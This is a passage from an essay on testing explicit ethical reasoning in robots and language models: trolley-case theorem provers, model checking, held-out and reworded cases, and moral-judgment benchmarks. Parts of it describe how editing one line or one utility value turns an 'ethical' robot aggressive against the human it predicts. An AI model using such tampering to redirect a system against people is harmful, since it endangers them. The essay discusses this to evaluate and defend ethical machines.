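Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the *wrong* button. Ending up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and ending up a metre away from it scores almost 1. The program computes this once for the human and once for the robot. A single line then decides which score to maximise:

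| Robot | Score it maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | Its own | Walks to the correct one and blocks the human | Walks to the correct one and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

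All three robots used the same prediction software. The aggressive robot had to predict what the human would do, and did so just as well as the ethical one.

The trolley program contains a line like this, which sets the utility of a death at −1. If that value is changed to 1, doing nothing scores +13 and the switch scores +5. The program then rules out the rescue, by steps as valid as before. It still would not permit a murder, because F3a requires the agent to intend one of the effects that now count as good, and the only intention in Γ is to keep P1 and P2 alive. An attacker would have to rewrite the duty too, so the doctrine gives a little more protection than a single score does.

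In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, combined with legislation. By the 2018 version, they doubted that anyone should put explicit ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They argue that explicit ethics makes a robot's behaviour depend on a few rules, which are an easy target for hackers. They think encryption or a check against a secure server would help but wouldn't stop attackers prepared to steal the keys.

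The experiment shows how small the edit can be. It doesn't show that robots without explicit ethics are safer, because Vanderelst and Winfield didn't attack one for comparison. They also don't mention that keeping the rules in one place helps an inspector who knows where they are, since a few lines can be checked for tampering much faster than an entire control program. Still, the Rensselaer group's ethical substrate would put one layer in charge of every action, so anyone who gained control of that layer could control everything the robot does.

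### In defence of the demonstrations

The demonstrations are still useful, because one working example is enough to refute the claim that something can't be done, and in 2014 that claim was worth refuting. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues could find only three lines of work that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. These were the akratic Nao, their own experiments, and GENETH, a system that learns ethical preferences from the judgments of professional ethicists.

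Proofs are also easier to inspect than most software. Suppose the program approves the switch and three people die on track 2. An investigator can open Γ, see that it lists only P3, and conclude that the error was in the description rather than the reasoning. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published the prover and the axioms for both trolley cases, so outsiders can already do this.

The errors that missing facts cause in F1 and F3b are hard to audit, because these conditions are met when there is no proof, which leaves the investigator nothing to read. A log would help. Bremner and colleagues gave their robot an "ethical black box" that records, with time stamps, its beliefs, the rules it applied and the options it compared. For a theorem prover, the log would also need to record whether each search finished or ran out of time.

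The third advantage is that the system is easy to repair. Adding two formulas that place P4 and P5 on the track changes the verdict at once, without retraining. An engineer who fixes a neural network by training it on more examples can't be sure what else has changed. But somebody must first notice that the formulas are missing, and nobody has much reason to look when the people who built the system also wrote the scenario's facts and the expected verdict.

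### How the field tested its machines

The Rensselaer group's testing was typical of its time. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) reviewed the systems researchers had built by then, covering 49 papers according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024). More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about evenly between formal proofs and tests against some standard.

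Tolmeijer et al. classify the double-effect paper under logical proofs, which establish that a system does what it should, given certain premises. They warn that such a proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, and that even a system with flawless logic still needs to be evaluated across different cases. The trolley runs would fit equally well under example scenarios, which they say give a first indication of what a machine can do but not a complete picture of its performance.

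Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare each case by hand, which probably explains some of the shortage of tests.

There was also no agreed set of correct answers. Popular opinion differs between cultures and has approved of slavery, experts disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed "ethical Turing test" that compares the machine's choice with an ethicist's, but this helps only where ethicists agree.

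Tolmeijer et al. add that the problem is smaller than it looks, because trolley-style dilemmas are rare and people mostly agree about ordinary situations. A tester could start with cases where the right choice is undisputed, such as when one of the two tracks is empty.

### Cases the builders never saw

A held-out case is one that the system's builders did not see or write while building the system. Held-out cases are the usual way to estimate coverage, and machine-learning researchers have used them for decades.

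The obvious test cases for the trolley program are the 17 problems from Hauser and colleagues' study that it never ran. They are not ideal, since the group had read the study, but they would be much better than nothing. Getting all 17 right would be meaningful evidence, because a program with 84% coverage would do so only about one time in twenty, if the 17 were a fair sample of the problems it might be given.

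Translating each story into formulas needs as much care as choosing the cases, because a translator who knows the expected verdict can reach it without meaning to. Writing "comfortable" instead of "not in pain" was enough to change the F4 result for the dying patient. So the builders should freeze the program first, and people who don't know the expected verdicts should then write the formulas. Two translators working separately would be better still, because each disagreement between them would reveal a choice that the doctrine leaves open.

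Outsiders can also supply the cases, and when they try to break a system, they tend to think of things its builders did not. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invites the public to send in everyday questions that current AI models still get wrong.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that deal with people in everyday situations, measures how often events depart from what was written in advance. Its simulated resident has a stock of prewritten reactions. When none fits, the simulator invents one or the resident stays silent. In runs with two leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 84% of the reactions came from the stock, 10% were invented and 6% were silence. The invented reactions switched the result between pass and fail in only 6 of 1,500 episodes. No comparable figure exists for Robert and the sparkbots, since all their moves are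 part of the story.

### Changing one thing at a time

Held-out cases show how often a system fails, but variants of a case are better for finding out why, because the tester changes one feature and knows how that should affect the verdict.

A recent example from outside ethics shows that a model can answer one question correctly and still fail on a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family. The lower figure matters more for a machine that has to be right every time. Random errors would account for most of the drop, since a model that misses 3% of questions at random would get four in a row right only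 about 89% of the time.

A theorem prover given the same formulas and enough time will reach the same result, so its failures should be systematic and easier to find by testing variants. In the switch case, for example, P3 can be moved along track 2 one position at a time. At position 7, the trolley hits P3 at moment 10, just early enough for the death to count. At position 8, the collision comes at moment 11, after the horizon, so the program doesn't count P3's death. If five people are at position 8, the program will kill all five to save two. A tester would find this in a few minutes by increasing P3's position, but the two published cases don't reveal it.

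*LUDIUS* also varies the rules. One edition of its benchmark reverses the norms to test whether the models follow the instructions they are given or fall back on habits from training. Of 57 combinations of model and episode that passed under the original norms, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. This is reassuring about the benchmark but less so about safety, since Vanderelst and Winfield's attacker would want a robot that reliably follows whatever norms it receives. A theorem prover would do equally well on this test, because it also applies whatever norms it is given.

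### Checking every state of a model

Held-out cases and variants sample the possibilities, whereas in model checking a program works through every possible run of a model and tests whether some property holds in each. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied model checking to the Bristol robot that tried to keep others out of a hole.

They rebuilt the case on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could move in a straight line to any square and would try to save a human in danger. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its own goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fell in, because in some layouts the hole lay between the robot and the second human.

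A failed check of this kind is useful because it identifies the layout that causes the failure, which a successful demonstration never does. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker claim that whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

The result also shows how much a model can differ from the world, even when verifiers have checked every state of the model. On the grid, the first human never fell into the hole, so the robot always saved somebody, whereas the physical robot had often saved nobody. Dennis and Slavkovik attribute most of the mismatch in the probabilities to differences between the two environments. The decision software also differed. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) recounts that the physical robot scored its options with numbers,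 and the verifiers converted that scoring into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it.

Bremner and colleagues narrowed this gap by extracting the model automatically from the Python code that made a robot's ethical choices. They fed that code every possible combination of inputs and checked it against three rules based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obedience second and self-preservation third. With two possible tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each check took under a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the first attempt after a week. They then assumed that preferences never run in a circle, and each check finished in about three days, over 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two tasks.

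Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. Their simplifying assumptions can also be wrong, and they suggest running a monitor on the finished robot that reacts when one of them fails to hold.

The toy railway would suit this treatment. If each track had ten positions, numbered from 0, and each position were empty or held one person, there would be 2²⁰ layouts, about a million. At the two to three seconds the published switch case took, one computer could work through them in about a month. It could check that the program never approves a switch that kills more people than it saves. With a horizon of 10, the check would soon find that the program approves the switch when one person is at position 4 on track 1 and two people are at positions 8 and 9 on track 2. But the check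 would still miss anything nobody had thought to add to the railway, such as a locked switch or a bystander with a grudge.

### Language models and reworded cases

All these tests take less work if nobody has to write formulas. Language models can process a case in plain English, and researchers have recently given them many trolley problems and everyday disputes.

*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, is close to the Rensselaer set-up. One of its prompts describes the footbridge case and supplies a ranked list of rules. The top rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans, and the next is to minimise the number harmed. The model must return an action and a justification. The principle is explicit, as in DCEC, but the model itself has to work out which facts matter.

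If a model refuses or produces unreadable output, *CORDA* treats that as choosing to do nothing. On the footbridge, the top rule also requires doing nothing, so a model that returned gibberish would be scored as choosing correctly. F1 has the opposite default and treats silence as permission. Under either default, a tester should report failures to answer separately from answers.

The larger worry about language models is that their verdicts change with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge many versions of 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models were asked the same thing twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Changing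 how the models were asked had the largest effect. Agreement between versions was only 67.6% when the researchers moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict.

These were everyday quarrels, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now much less capable than the best models. More capable models may be more consistent. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional framing could reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, and that the effect was smaller in more capable models.

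Trolley cases can produce the same unsteadiness. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected 31 responses to trolley problems from one small model. The model firmly recommended pushing a concrete barrier onto the tracks in one variant, but declined to choose in another because the answer depends on one's values. It rated its confidence at 9 for the firm answer and 8 for the evasive one, so the ratings would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust. However, the variants differ in more than wording, and some change of verdict may be reasonable.

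A theorem prover does not have this problem with tone, because it gives identical formulas the same verdict however the story was told. A language model could therefore write the formulas and ShadowProver could reach the verdict, which would remove most of the typing and still produce a proof that people can read. But the translation into formulas would then be sensitive to wording. If a retelling in the third person led the model to leave out P5, ShadowProver would produce a valid proof that the switch is permissible.

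This suggests a test that needs no answer key. A tester could write one trolley case in twenty ways, have the model translate each version into formulas, and compare the twenty sets before running the prover. If the sets list different people on the track, at least one translation is wrong.
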